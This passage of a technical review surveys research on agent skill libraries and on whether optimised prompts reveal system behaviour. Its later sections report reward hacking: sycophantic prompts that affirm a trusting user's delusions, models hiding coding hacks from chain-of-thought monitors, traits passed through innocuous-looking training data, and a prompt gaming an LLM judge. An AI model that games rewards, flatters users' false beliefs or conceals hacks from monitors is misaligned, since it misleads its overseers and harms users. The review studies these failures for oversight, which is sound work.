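This evidence comes from one research group's studies of two systems, using models that are now old. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also suspect that TroVE's questions offered little to reuse, because they vary widely and Python's standard libraries already cover what they share. Better-suited tasks might give a different result. But the studies set a standard for later claims about libraries, which is to count how often the system reuses its skills and to give the comparison system the same compute.

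### How much skills written by people help

It is easier to test whether a skill helps at all. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest such test so far, has 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Most would take a human specialist between one and four hours. Each task comes with skills that people selected or wrote, and with a program that checks the result. The researchers ran every task with and without the skills, three times each, on 18 combinations of model and harness.

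The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, perhaps because models have learned more about those two fields in training. The pass rate also depended on the harness. With skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.2% of the tasks in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness.

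Li and colleagues required contributors to write skills for a whole class of problems, and rejected any with expected outputs or numbers specific to the task, because a skill that contained the answer would make the test worthless. The task instructions don't name the skills, so the agent has to find them from their descriptions, as it would in ordinary use. The researchers didn't run a control with irrelevant text of the same length, so they can't rule out that some of the gain came from a longer prompt.

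SkillsBench tests only whether a skill helps with a single task. Each task has its own skills, and an agent carries nothing from one task to the next.

### What an audit found in the benchmark

Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, compared the instructions, skills and checking programs of the SkillsBench tasks and reanalysed 7,554 of the runs. They found that in three tasks the checking program applied a rule that was in the skill but not in the instructions.

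One of these tasks is to calculate a distance related to an earthquake. The answer must be within 0.01 km of the reference, which the task's author calculated with a particular map projection. The projection's name appears only in the skill. An agent that used the standard formula for distances on a sphere would find the right earthquake, report 3,553 km instead of 3,878 km, and fail. Another task is to make a spreadsheet with formulas, but the checking program reads only the results saved in the file. Zhang and Long made two workbooks with identical formulas. The one with saved results passed all six tests, and the other passed three. The third task's instructions don't define what counts as a flood.

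Skills raised the average score on these three tasks by 74.6 points. The tasks made up 4% of the paired comparisons but 18% of the total gain. In the audit's data, the average gain from skills was 18.7 points with the three tasks and 16.1 without them. These figures don't correct the original study's 16.6 points, because the audit selected and weighted runs differently. The hidden rules don't account for all of the 74.6 points, since the skills also give useful general advice. Most of the average gain remains without the three tasks, so the audit's data still support the claim that a skill helps once.

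The audit casts more doubt on the evidence that skills sometimes cause harm. Li and colleagues reported lower scores with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. In records of the runs, they found skills that prescribed needlessly heavy procedures or replaced a better approach the agent would have taken by itself. Zhang and Long found 17 tasks with a negative average effect in their data, but none of these losses was statistically significant, while 26 gains were. One task on clustering clouds on Mars showed a gain of 38.1 points in one batch of runs and a loss of 28.2 in another, with the same skill files.

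With only three runs per condition, chance alone produces many apparent losses. Zhang and Long calculate that if skills had no effect, about 328 of their 1,421 comparisons would have shown a loss, but only 169 did. Some harm may still be real. When they selected the comparisons with an apparent loss and checked them against runs they had set aside, the average loss was 9.9 points, down from 56.2. A test of this size can reliably detect a loss on an individual task only if the true loss is at least about 24 points.

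### Skills that agents write for themselves

For gains to compound without constant human work, agents must be able to write useful skills. Li and colleagues tested this on three of their 18 combinations. The agent first wrote skills for the task, helped by an Anthropic skill for writing skills, and then attempted the task with only the skills it had written. The table gives changes in percentage points from the pass rate without skills.

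| Agent | Pass rate without skills | Change with human-curated skills | Change with self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 | −11.5 |

All three agents did worse with their own skills than with none. Records of the runs suggest three reasons: the agents sometimes didn't open the skills they had written, writing them took effort away from the task, and some skills contained wrong advice stated with confidence. Only the third is a fault in the advice itself, so the losses don't measure how useful the skills would be to another agent. The audit covered only the human-curated skills, so it doesn't affect these figures.

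The agents also wrote these skills before trying the task, so they had no failed run to learn from and no score for judging whether a skill worked. An optimiser such as GEPA has both. The natural next test is to let agents revise their skills using failed runs and scores.

### Skill∞ and the skill for improving skills

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this on 83 SkillsBench tasks. An agent reads the record of a run, works out why it failed and writes one or two revised skills. It scores them, and a separate reviewer agent rejects any revision that makes no real change or that the first agent never opens. The search tries up to four candidates for each task.

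The instructions for this procedure are themselves a skill, which Tao and colleagues call the meta-skill. Before the main experiment, the agent uses the procedure to revise the meta-skill. It judges each version m by the average improvement it brings about on a set of practice tasks:

meta-score(m) = average of (score of the final skill − score of the starting skill)

All the results below come from Codex with GPT-6 Luna, with five trials per task.

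| Source of the skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No skill | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent before the task | 42.9% |
| SkillEvolver, an earlier optimiser with a fixed procedure | 54.5% |
| Skill∞ with the original meta-skill | 55.9% |
| Human-curated | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ with the improved meta-skill | 60.7% |

The agent again scored lower with skills it had written itself than with no skill, though by only 2.6 points. Once it could test and revise its skills, it did about as well as with the human-curated ones, even with the original meta-skill. The improved meta-skill added another 4.8 points.

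The optimiser has one advantage in the comparison with human-curated skills, because people wrote those skills independently of the benchmark, whereas the meta-skill instructs the agent to read the checking programs and reference solutions of its training tasks. The audit of SkillsBench showed that knowing how a checking program works can raise scores substantially. An optimised skill can therefore outscore a human-curated one partly by recording what the checker accepts, much as an optimised prompt can fit its metric.

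The 4.8-point gain from the improved meta-skill is the better evidence on compounding, because both versions of Skill∞ had the same access to the checking programs. Compared with an agent with no skill, optimisation raised the pass rate by 10.4 points with the original meta-skill and 15.2 points with the improved one. The earlier improvement thus made the later gain about 46% larger, which fits the definition of compounding for one step.

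Extra computation probably doesn't explain the difference. Improving the meta-skill used about as many tokens as optimising 11 ordinary skills. Spread over 83 tasks, this adds roughly 13% to the tokens used for each. On a subset of tasks where optimisation worked especially well, Tao and colleagues found that raising the number of candidates from one to eight increased the pass rate from 47.5% to 82.5%, or about 12 points for each doubling. At that rate, 13% more search would add about 2 points on those tasks, and presumably less on the full set. This estimate is rough, and a direct comparison with equal token use would be more convincing.

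The agent's first revision of the meta-skill corrected a weakness in how it chose between candidates. The original version had accepted a new skill that only tied with the old one, even though the same fault remained. The revised version required evidence that the new skill had made progress on the fault, and its meta-score rose from 0.55 to 0.83. The agent followed this version to make a second revision, which also scored 0.83. It kept the second revision after checking that it had fixed the intended fault. It then tried two more revisions and kept neither.

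In the toy calculation, a gain of 0.28 followed by a gain of 0 gives r = 0. The search may have stopped too early to show whether gains compound, because the budget allowed only four revisions and a meta-score of 0.83 leaves little room below the maximum of 1. So far, though, Skill∞ looks like one successful round of search over the method of improvement, whose result the system then reused 83 times, which is useful to a developer but far from compounding growth.

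The gain from the improved meta-skill was also uneven. Pass rates rose by 24.0 points in mathematics, which had only five tasks, and by 22.2 in media production. They fell by about 3 points in cybersecurity and natural science and by 5.4 in industrial tasks. The system writes a separate skill for each task, and these skills don't build on one another. Only the meta-skill carries over, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a library of ordinary skills compounds as Voyager's seemed to.

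### Learning over a sequence of tasks

*SKILLFLOW* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that. It has 166 tasks in 20 families, and the tasks in a family follow the same workflow with different material. In one family, the agent compares old PDF records with a current spreadsheet to find what has changed. The agent starts each family with an empty skill library and works through eight or nine tasks in order of difficulty. After each task, the model receives a record of the run and a description of what was wrong or missing, and it can add, revise or delete skills before the next one.

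The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with and without this process for six of the 11 models, along with the average number of skills each model created per family.

| Model | Without skills | With an evolving library | Change | Skills per family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.65 | 71.08 | +8.43 | 1.05 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 28.31 | 34.94 | +6.63 | 2.50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.42 | 56.02 | +0.60 | 1.50 |
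| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.63 | 56.63 | 0 | 2.55 |
| Qwen-Coder-Next | 45.18 | 44.58 | −0.60 | 5.45 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 52.41 | 46.39 | −6.02 | 1.10 |

Six of the 11 models improved, one stayed the same and four got worse. A change of 0.60 points is a single task out of 166, so most of the losses are too small to mean much. The average change across the 11 models was a gain of about 1.8 points.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 more tasks with its library. When Zhao and colleagues gave it the full record of its earlier attempts instead of skills, it did worse than with no history at all. The completion rate for this control is 51.04% in the main text of their paper and 47.41% in the appendix, both well below 62.65%. The benefit therefore seems to come from turning experience into a short procedure. Stored skills can thus help with later work when the model is suitable and the tasks are closely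 related.

When a model wrote an incorrect skill early in a family of tasks, it often repeated the error in later ones. Zhao and colleagues found that nearly every model could write a skill, but models differed much more in whether they could recognise and repair a bad one. In the toy calculation, an uncorrected error in a skill can make later gains negative.

How often a model used its skills was a poor guide to their value. Kimi K2.5 used a stored skill in about two-thirds of the tasks and completed only one more task than before. GPT-5.3 Codex used a stored skill in 85% of the tasks and completed ten fewer than before. Researchers who count reuse, as the studies of LEGO-Prover and TroVE recommend, therefore also need to check whether the reuse helped.

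The benchmark's design limits the evidence it can provide about compounding. Zhao and colleagues empty the library after every family, so they don't test whether a skill remains useful beyond nine tasks or in a different kind of work. The later tasks are also harder, which would hide a rising benefit in the raw scores. An average over a family would look the same whether the first skill helped equally with every later task or each new skill made the next one better.

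### The cost of a larger library

Skills are accumulating. Li and colleagues counted about 37,000 public skills in January 2026 and about 2 million in a later survey, although a skill listed in several places may count more than once. If each addition made the existing skills harder to find or use, r would fall as the library grew.

There are some signs that skills help less when there are many of them or they are very long. On SkillsBench, tasks that came with one skill gained 18.0 points and tasks with two or three gained 19.0, but tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. Short and standard-length skills raised pass rates by 19.0 and 21.5 points, while the most exhaustive ones added only 0.7. These comparisons are between different tasks, so tasks with many or very long skills may be harder to help with. Still, the results are consistent with *SKILLFLOW*, where Qwen-Coder-Next wrote more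 than five skills per task family, used them in only 12% of its tasks and gained nothing.

One drawback of adding skills is that the agent must choose from a longer list of descriptions. Zhang and Long report that OpenHands listed 48 built-in skills ahead of the task's own skills in 155 of the 184 prompts that the benchmark's maintainers examined. The whole list ran to about 15,000 characters, nearly twice Codex's fallback limit of 8,000. The task's own skills made up between 2% and 13% of the entries. For the three models that ran in both OpenHands and their own company's harness, the average gain from skills was 15.3 points in OpenHands and 20.9 in the other harness. The long list may have contributed to the smaller gain in OpenHands, but three models are too few to tell, and the harnesses differ in other ways.

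Choosing becomes harder when skills overlap. *SkillZip* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one skill for cleaning data files and another for making pivot tables, which summarise data by category. Both contain the same routine for tidying column headings and checking the number of rows. A request that needs only this routine matches both skills, so the agent loads both, along with instructions it doesn't need. *SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites work on larger libraries in which agents failed not only because the prompt had grown longer but also because they selected the wrong skill.

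SkillZip deals with overlap by splitting skills into sections and storing each shared routine once, with its inputs and checks. At run time, it gives the agent only the sections that the task needs. Tan and colleagues report that this shrank the library by a factor of 3.46 and raised success in the household game ALFWorld by up to 12.2 points over the best alternative. They also report that its advantage in finding the right skill held for libraries of 200 to 100,000 skills. If other researchers confirm this, search may not limit the growth of libraries.

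How a single skill is organised matters less. Chen and colleagues rewrote skills for 82 SkillsBench tasks in two forms with the same content. One put everything in a single document, and the other had a short main file that pointed to further files. Agents opened more than three times as many resources with the second form but passed only 17 more of the 410 trials.

Someone also has to decide which skills to remove. SkillOps looks for duplicates. A more direct approach would be to drop a skill whenever the agent succeeds without it, but Zhang and Long show that this can inflate the agent's measured score. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of passing a task, with or without a certain skill. It will pass three runs in a row without the skill about 34% of the time. If a developer then drops the skill and uses those same three runs to score the agent, the score will be 100%, although the agent's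 chance of passing is still 70%.

When the researchers tested such rules on the recorded runs, the rules seemed to raise the average score by 2 to 3 points. But the apparent gain was even larger after they shuffled the labels showing which runs had used a skill, which removed any real effect. On runs not used to make the decisions, none of the rules improved the score significantly. More runs would help, but they are expensive. With ten runs per condition on each of 18 combinations of model and harness, or 360 runs for one task, a developer could reliably detect a harmful skill only if it lowered the pass rate by about 13 points or more.

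## Whether reading an optimised prompt reveals what the system will do

According to the fourth premise, reading and checking an artifact tells a reviewer what the system will do. But a reviewer can understand every word of an inspectable prompt and still predict the system's behaviour wrongly. For the premise to hold, the text needs three properties:

| Property | Meaning | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
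| Readable | A person understands the text | Ask someone to explain what each instruction requires |
| Faithful | The stated instruction causes the behaviour | Delete the instruction and see whether the behaviour stops |
| Complete | No relevant behaviour is missing from the text | Run the system and look for behaviour that a reader would not have predicted |

The sentence about working out the year of an event is readable. It is faithful if it causes `write_query` to search for the year, so that deleting it would make the module return to queries such as "Eiffel Tower opening". If the model would have looked up the year anyway, the sentence has no effect, and a reader will wrongly credit it with one. The prompt is incomplete if the module also does something relevant that no instruction mentions, such as leaving people's names out of its queries.

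No prompt can fully describe what a system will do, because most of the system's behaviour comes from the model's weights. At best, an optimised prompt is a complete record of what the optimiser changed. That record would still be valuable to a reviewer who had already tested the model with its original prompt, since she would only need to examine the changes.

### Prompts that describe a hack

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, tested whether an optimiser writes down a dishonest strategy when the metric rewards one. They built three environments, each a set of tasks with a deliberately flawed reward function:

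- Hinted MMLU uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Half the questions include a hint that points to a wrong answer. The reward function favours following the hint if there is one and answering correctly otherwise.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about incorrect or speculative ideas. The model also sees "memories" of past conversations, which show that some users follow AI advice uncritically and others are sceptical. The reward function favours agreeing with the trusting users' false beliefs.
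- In Word Chain, the model links words through common phrases, as in ROCK → ROLL → DICE, and then criticises its own chain. A language model grades the work and reads the criticism too, so a model that admits a weak link can lose marks for its honesty.

In each environment, Biddulph and Carroll used GEPA to rewrite a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. Separately, they trained a model's weights with reinforcement learning on the same rewards.

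Developers often look for reward hacking in a trained model by monitoring its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Biddulph and Carroll point out several weaknesses in this approach. Some models write no reasoning, and others may come to reason in a form that people can't follow. A model can also make a single-step decision without writing it down. Monitoring covers only tasks that have already come up, so it can miss a strategy for rare inputs. When monitoring does reveal a hack, it gives the developer no direct way to edit the hack out.

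Biddulph and Carroll compared the two methods across a range of hacking rates. They checked whether GEPA's optimised prompts described the hack and whether models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned it in their chain of thought. A significant majority of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent hacking described the strategy. The trained models mentioned it less consistently when they hacked at similar rates. This held in all three environments.

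The difference was especially clear in Targeted Sycophancy. The trained models' reasoning sometimes showed that they didn't believe the user's delusion, but it very rarely mentioned that they treated trusting users differently. With GEPA, both the prompt and the model's reasoning clearly described this different treatment.

The environments favoured GEPA in one respect, because Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks where a model can hack without reasoning about it first. In coding, a hack usually takes some planning, and they say that a monitor can usually detect it in the chain of thought. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) casts doubt on this. It reports that models trained on coding tasks often hid or disguised their hacks in their reasoning when the system prompt framed hacking as wrong. Monitoring the reasoning could also miss hacks in the code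 even when the models had no incentive to conceal them.

A reviewer can also find a strategy that is stated only once in a prompt, whereas a monitor can find it only if it appears in the reasoning for an answer the monitor happens to read. The same advantage applies to milder hacks, such as those Singhal and colleagues measured, where the optimised prompts contained the invented requirements.

### Editing the sycophancy prompt

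One of GEPA's prompts for Targeted Sycophancy includes sample replies that almost exactly fit two users who believe the tiles in their home are tracking them. The user with a history of checking advice with doctors and lawyers is told that there is no scientific evidence for the idea and that the brain tends to find patterns in noise. The user who does whatever the AI suggests is told that companies can hide tracking chips in materials and that signal-blocking pouches would help.

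Biddulph and Carroll edit such prompts in two ways. They shorten them by automatically removing parts that don't contribute to the reward, and they sanitise them by removing only the instructions that describe the hack. The table paraphrases the sycophancy prompt at each stage.

| Part of the prompt | Full version | Shortened | Shortened and sanitised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting users by their memories | Sceptics consult professionals and check facts. Believers follow advice without review | Kept | Removed |
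| Reply to a sceptic | Deny the suspicion and cite psychology, stress and fatigue | Kept | Kept, now for every user |
| Reply to a believer | Confirm the suspicion and cite covert surveillance, embedded technology and quantum mechanics | Kept | Removed |
| Practical advice | Therapy for a sceptic, encryption or shielding for a believer | Kept | Therapy only |
| Style and layout | Heavy bold type, no section headings, a fixed order of paragraphs | Removed | Removed |
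| Sample replies | One for each type of user | Removed | Removed |

The last column is an illustration, because the experiments didn't apply both edits to the same prompt. A language model did the sanitising, but Biddulph and Carroll think a person could do it carefully, since each optimisation run leaves only one prompt to read.

After the prompts were sanitised, the hacking rate generally fell. The flawed reward that GEPA had optimised also fell, while the true reward, which measures what the developers wanted, rose. The prompts had therefore contained legitimate advice as well as the hack, and sanitising left much of that advice in place.

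Removing the instructions reduced the behaviour they described, which is good evidence that they were faithful. Shortening the prompts provides a rough comparison, because it removes text that makes no difference to the reward, such as the rules about bold type. The prompts therefore contained some instructions that affected the reward and others that didn't. A reviewer can't tell which are which by reading alone, and might spend as long on the layout rules as on the two lines that sort users by how trusting they are.

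The prompts also contained information about the reward function unrelated to hacking. GEPA's sycophancy prompts often recommended sending sceptical users to mental-health professionals. The reward function for those users included a criterion that the response should "suggest talking to a human". A developer who had forgotten this criterion could have rediscovered it by reading the prompt.

A careful reader can find another problem in the sanitised sycophancy prompt without running it. The prompt instructs the model to deny every user's suspicion and suggest therapy, so a person who correctly suspects that her former partner has put a tracker in her car could get that reply. Even the true reward would probably miss this risk, because all the users in this environment ask about incorrect or speculative ideas, and it would rarely penalise a denial.

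### Behaviour that the prompt leaves out

An optimised prompt won't necessarily mention something the model already does, because adding that instruction wouldn't raise the reward. Biddulph and Carroll ran into this problem with an earlier version of Word Chain. The task asked the model to explain "with a ruthlessly critical eye" how strong each phrase was, but even before optimisation the model often wrote no criticism, which was the behaviour the flawed reward favoured. They changed the task to ask for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. The model then behaved more honestly before optimisation, which gave the optimiser something to change.

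This is a failure of completeness, and it could be common. Developers train many current models with reinforcement learning before anyone optimises a prompt for them, so the models may already have learned hacks that no later prompt describes. A reviewer who finds nothing suspicious in the prompt can conclude only that the optimiser didn't write a hack into it. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that researchers may have to start with a model that doesn't already hack to measure whether an environment encourages hacking.

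Further training can also add behaviour without changing the prompt. In one part of *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, four models learned about the test environment from synthetic documents and then went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Their system prompt didn't mention reward hacking, but all four learned to do it. Similarly, reading the pseudo-program in a Program-as-Weights file doesn't fully reveal what the file will do, because the compiler puts part of what it adds in the adapter.

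Biddulph and Carroll also found that in two of the three environments, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. A developer who deploys the model with the optimised prompt gets a lower score, but the prompt can still describe everything the optimiser added. If she instead wants the prompt to explain what a model trained with reinforcement learning has learned, the lower score suggests that it omits some of that model's strategies. Some of these may be hard to put into words.

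They partly closed this gap by showing GEPA examples of how a trained model, the teacher, handled the same tasks. The examples improved the prompts even without the teacher's chain of thought, so the method could work with a teacher whose reasoning is missing or unreadable. But the resulting prompt is an attempt to reproduce the teacher's behaviour, and even a prompt that earns nearly the same reward may use a different strategy.

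### Instructions with effects they don't state

In a few cases, sanitising removed the main description of a hack but left phrases that still encouraged it. Hacking fell compared with the original prompt, but it didn't stop. Two of these phrases came from different environments:

- In Hinted MMLU, some hints took the form of a fake Python script that seemed to grade the answer. The leftover instruction was "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script." It made the model copy the answer from the script more often.
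- In Targeted Sycophancy, the leftover instruction was to use jargon such as "Neurological", "Quantum", "Surveillance" and "RFID". It tended to make the model support the user's beliefs with pseudoscience.

Anyone can read these sentences, but neither states the behaviour it causes. The sentence about the logic engine describes a role, and it does harm only when a question contains something that looks like a grading script. A reviewer who didn't know about the hints would have little reason to object to it. Biddulph and Carroll expect that people could notice odd phrases like these and consider whether they might be hacks. That seems reasonable for the list of jargon, which is strange advice for talking to someone in distress, but less reasonable for the role description.

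An instruction can also fail to prevent the behaviour it forbids. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* tested five versions of a system prompt that described three ways to cheat on coding tasks. The versions ranged from asking for the hacks to prohibiting them. During reinforcement learning, prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking but didn't prevent it in any of the four models, although a reviewer who read only the prompt would have seen a clear rule against cheating. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, could still identify the methods as reward hacks but described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking.

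The result shows that a reviewer can't assume a model follows a rule because the rule is clear, especially if further training has rewarded the model for breaking it. But the training here changed the model's weights, which GEPA doesn't change, so the result isn't evidence that optimised prompts in general are unreliable.

Reading the final prompt may not reveal why the optimiser chose it either. In *Reflection in the Dark* (2026), Liu, Xia and colleagues gave GEPA a defective starting prompt for the school maths problems in GSM8K, and optimisation lowered accuracy from 23.81% to 13.50%. They argue that a developer can't easily follow where the search went wrong because GEPA doesn't label the fault that each change is meant to fix. Their own system, VISTA, forms hypotheses about the failures separately from rewriting the prompt, and labels each hypothesis. A reviewer can then test a specific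 hypothesis, although it may be wrong.

### Examples and random-looking strings

A demonstration can be readable and still leave the reader to guess the rule behind it. Suppose an optimiser had kept only the two sample replies about the tiles, without the labels for sceptics and believers. A reviewer would see one user told that the fear was groundless and another told that it was justified. She might guess that the model should judge the evidence in each case, or that the replies were there to show a tone of voice. She could not learn from the text that the difference depended on how trusting the user was.

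Biddulph and Carroll identify examples as a simple way for a prompt to cause hacking without explaining it. The maths program that Khattab and colleagues compiled showed a harmless version of this effect, in which reasoning in the demonstrations' answer fields led the model to reason too. More worryingly, a model may infer something much broader than the examples seem to teach. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites work that found that narrow examples in a prompt can make a model's behaviour broadly misaligned. A reviewer of demonstrations therefore has to consider both the rule the optimiser was rewarding and the rule the model will infer.

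A prompt can work without being readable. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) reports that an unintelligible prompt can often replace a natural-language one and make the model behave in a similar way. Optimisers such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) can produce such prompts. GCG uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which replacement tokens would bring the output closer to a target, and keeps those that do, whether or not the resulting prompt makes sense to people.

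Storing what a system learns as text is therefore not enough to make it readable. GEPA's prompts are readable because a language model writes them, and language models tend to write ordinary prose. Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely uninterpretable prompt from GEPA, and they don't expect one unless someone trains the prompt-writing model to produce it. A reviewer would notice if she couldn't understand a prompt, but she is less likely to notice that a fluent sentence has an effect it doesn't state.

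### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Some compilers, such as DSPy's `BootstrapFinetune`, train weights on examples that a person can read. Research on subliminal learning shows that reading every example may not reveal what the model will learn. In the standard experiment, researchers give a teacher model a system prompt telling it to love cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers. They train a student model on the results, and the student can come to prefer cats, although the training data contain only numbers. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. More serious traits, including misaligned behaviour, can pass through data in the same way.

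Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, looked for a readable description of what such data teach. They kept the student's weights fixed and searched for a system prompt that would make the model likely to produce the same data. For a candidate prompt s, the average loss is

L(s) = average of −log p(y | x, s) = H + D(s* ‖ s)

Here x is a request to continue a sequence, y is the teacher's response and s* is the teacher's system prompt. H measures the randomness in the teacher's responses, which doesn't depend on s. D measures how far the model's predictions under s are from its predictions under s*. It is never negative and is zero when s = s*, so s* gives the lowest possible loss and, under mild conditions, is the only prompt that does. In theory, then, the numbers are enough to determine the sentence about loving cats, even though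 no reader could find it in them.

The proof concerns the average over unlimited data, and real datasets are finite and filtered. Searching through all possible prompts is also impractical. Hu and colleagues developed an approximate method called SALVE, which works in three steps:

1. It trains a soft prompt, a list of numerical vectors that takes the place of the words in the system prompt. Because the vectors can change by tiny amounts, this search is much easier than a search over words.
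2. It asks the same model to repeat its system prompt, so the model puts the soft prompt into words.
3. It builds the final text one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it samples 16 continuations of each of the four best drafts and keeps the four that best predict a batch of 256 training examples.

SALVE was tested with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on number data from teachers that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs of each method per animal. The table shows some of the results. A lower loss means the prompt fits the number data better. The preference column shows how often the model, given the prompt, named the teacher's animal as its favourite.

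| Prompt | Loss on the number data | Preference for the animal | Prompts that name the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own prompt | 0.410 | 98% | – |
| Empty prompt | 0.523 | 4% | – |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 9% | 0 of 20 |
| GCG | 0.470 | 7% | 0 of 20 |
| GCG with a penalty for unnatural text | 0.517 | 7% | 0 of 20 |
| LARGO, an earlier soft-prompt method | 0.449 | 38% | 7 of 20 |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 88% | 18 of 20 |

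OPRO is the closest of these methods to GEPA, because a language model writes the prompts in both. Its best prompt for the cat data, which told the model to be a strict solver of number puzzles, was readable and described the visible task but left out the trait. GCG found prompts that fitted the data better, but they were gibberish. When Hu and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural text, the prompts became more fluent but lost nearly all of the improvement in fit. Only SALVE reliably found a prompt that was both readable and informative about the trait.

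A more direct test of the fourth premise used real preference data, which pairs better responses with worse ones. Hu and colleagues used a known method to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs that subtly favoured either sycophancy or misalignment. The selected pairs appear unrelated to the trait, but training on them increased it in all five student models tested. SALVE then searched for prompts that would have a similar effect to the training. An auditor language model read each prompt and made five predictions about how the student's behaviour might have changed, and a separate model judged whether any matched the trait. Hu and colleagues repeated this ten times for each prompt and used the success rate as the prompt's score.

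For almost every student model, at least one of three SALVE runs produced a prompt with a high score. Prompts from randomly chosen preference data almost always scored near zero, so the auditor wasn't succeeding just by including sycophancy or misalignment in every set of guesses. An auditor can therefore use a prompt to predict effects of training that they couldn't predict by reading the training data.

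Individual prompts were much less reliable. Hu and colleagues printed one randomly chosen prompt from each quarter of the ranking. For sycophancy, the scores were 1.0, 1.0, 0.1 and 0.0, which suggests that at least a quarter of those prompts gave the auditor almost no useful information. One of the failures began "It's me, a friend. I've got the best movie for you." Even a successful prompt could contain invented material. One included an instruction never to say anything negative about people, which is a fair clue to sycophancy, but also a warning that the model was judgmental about carbs. An auditor who took every sentence seriously would have predicted behaviour unrelated to the data.

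SALVE also had more trouble when the teacher's preference came from a direct change to its internal activity instead of a prompt. In roughly a third of these runs, the search considered a prompt that named the animal but rejected it. The search was working correctly, but the trait accounted for so little of the data that a more generic prompt fitted better overall. Hu and colleagues suggest that a prompt can express less than a change to the weights, so the search must "lossily compress" the effects of training. The hidden preference may be what gets lost. As a possible remedy, they propose searching for several prompts instead of one.

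The prompt can also describe a trait that the student doesn't show. SALVE recovered the preferred animal from data that had little effect on two Llama models under ordinary training, so those prompts would have wrongly predicted the students' behaviour. The same data did change the students when Hu and colleagues altered the training, either by adding 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt or by training only the part of the model that represents individual tokens. The recovered prompts therefore described the data accurately, but the data's effect on the student depended on the training method.

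Each of these datasets contained one planted trait, which Hu and colleagues already knew, but ordinary training data may teach many things at once. When they mixed the number data with unrelated numbers, SALVE still identified the animal as long as the mixture changed the student's preference. However, they expect messier datasets to require a more expressive method.

### Small edits and large effects

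Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares reward hacking when developers change weights, select among outputs, or revise persistent text such as a prompt. The framework builds on the Proxy Compression Hypothesis from *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), which holds that a metric reduces a complex goal to a limited signal and that optimisation amplifies the signal's errors. If a scorer favours long answers, for example, training can make a model wordier, selection can keep the longest candidates, and a prompt optimiser can add an instruction to elaborate. A reviewer can read that instruction. Wahi accepts this as a real advantage but argues that a small, readable edit can still have effects that are hard to foresee.

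Limiting how much a prompt's text changes does not limit how much the system's behaviour changes. A developer might allow only one changed sentence per round, which makes each change easy to review. But one sentence can alter most of a system's answers, while a page of added text may have almost no effect. A limit on behaviour would instead restrict how much the distribution of answers changes.

With a limit on behaviour, it is possible to calculate how much worse the metric's errors can become. Let g be the average amount by which the metric overrates the system's outputs, and let g₀ be the same amount before the change. If the metric's errors on individual outputs span a range of width M, then

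|g − g₀| ≤ M√(d/2)

where d is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of outputs is from the old one. If both the metric and the true quality run from 0 to 1, M is at most 2. A change with d = 0.02 can then raise the average overrating by at most 0.2. The number of edited words gives no value for d, so it can't support this guarantee.

A small change in behaviour can be worse than a large one. Wahi gives an example with three equally worthless outputs, one of which wrongly receives full marks from the metric. At first, the system produces each output a third of the time. One change makes it produce a correctly scored output 70% of the time and the overrated one 15%. Another, smaller change raises the overrated output to 40%. By Wahi's measure, the first change moves the system about twenty times as far, but only the second makes the metric more misleading. A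 reviewer therefore needs to know which outputs the metric scores wrongly, as well as how much the behaviour has changed.

A calculation with five invented outputs illustrates the same point about prompts. Wahi models a prompt as a limited way of shifting the outputs' probabilities. When the metric overrated rare, poor outputs, this limit gave some protection, and true quality rose from 0.31 to 0.60. When the metric overrated a poor output that was already common, true quality fell to about 0.04. Real prompts may not follow this simple model, so the figures don't estimate how often either result occurs.

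Wahi reports no new experiments with language models, and his practical evidence comes from production systems he has described elsewhere. In one system, a prompt change raised a language-model judge's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt included the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. A reviewer could easily have read the change as harmless advice on terminology. Only a measure of defects that didn't depend on the judge's view of the wording could show that the system hadn't improved.

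In a separate incident, corrupted labels in the test data led an optimiser to remove correct compliance rules from a prompt. A reviewer who read only the new version might find nothing wrong, because every remaining instruction could be sensible. To notice the loss, she would have to compare the two versions and know why the missing rules were there.

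## When one safety review is relied on many times

The fifth premise is that a single review of an artifact stays valid each time someone reuses it. If it holds, even a careful review takes little time per use. If a reviewer spends five hours on the expenses skill and her colleagues then run it 10,000 times, the review averages 1.8 seconds per run.

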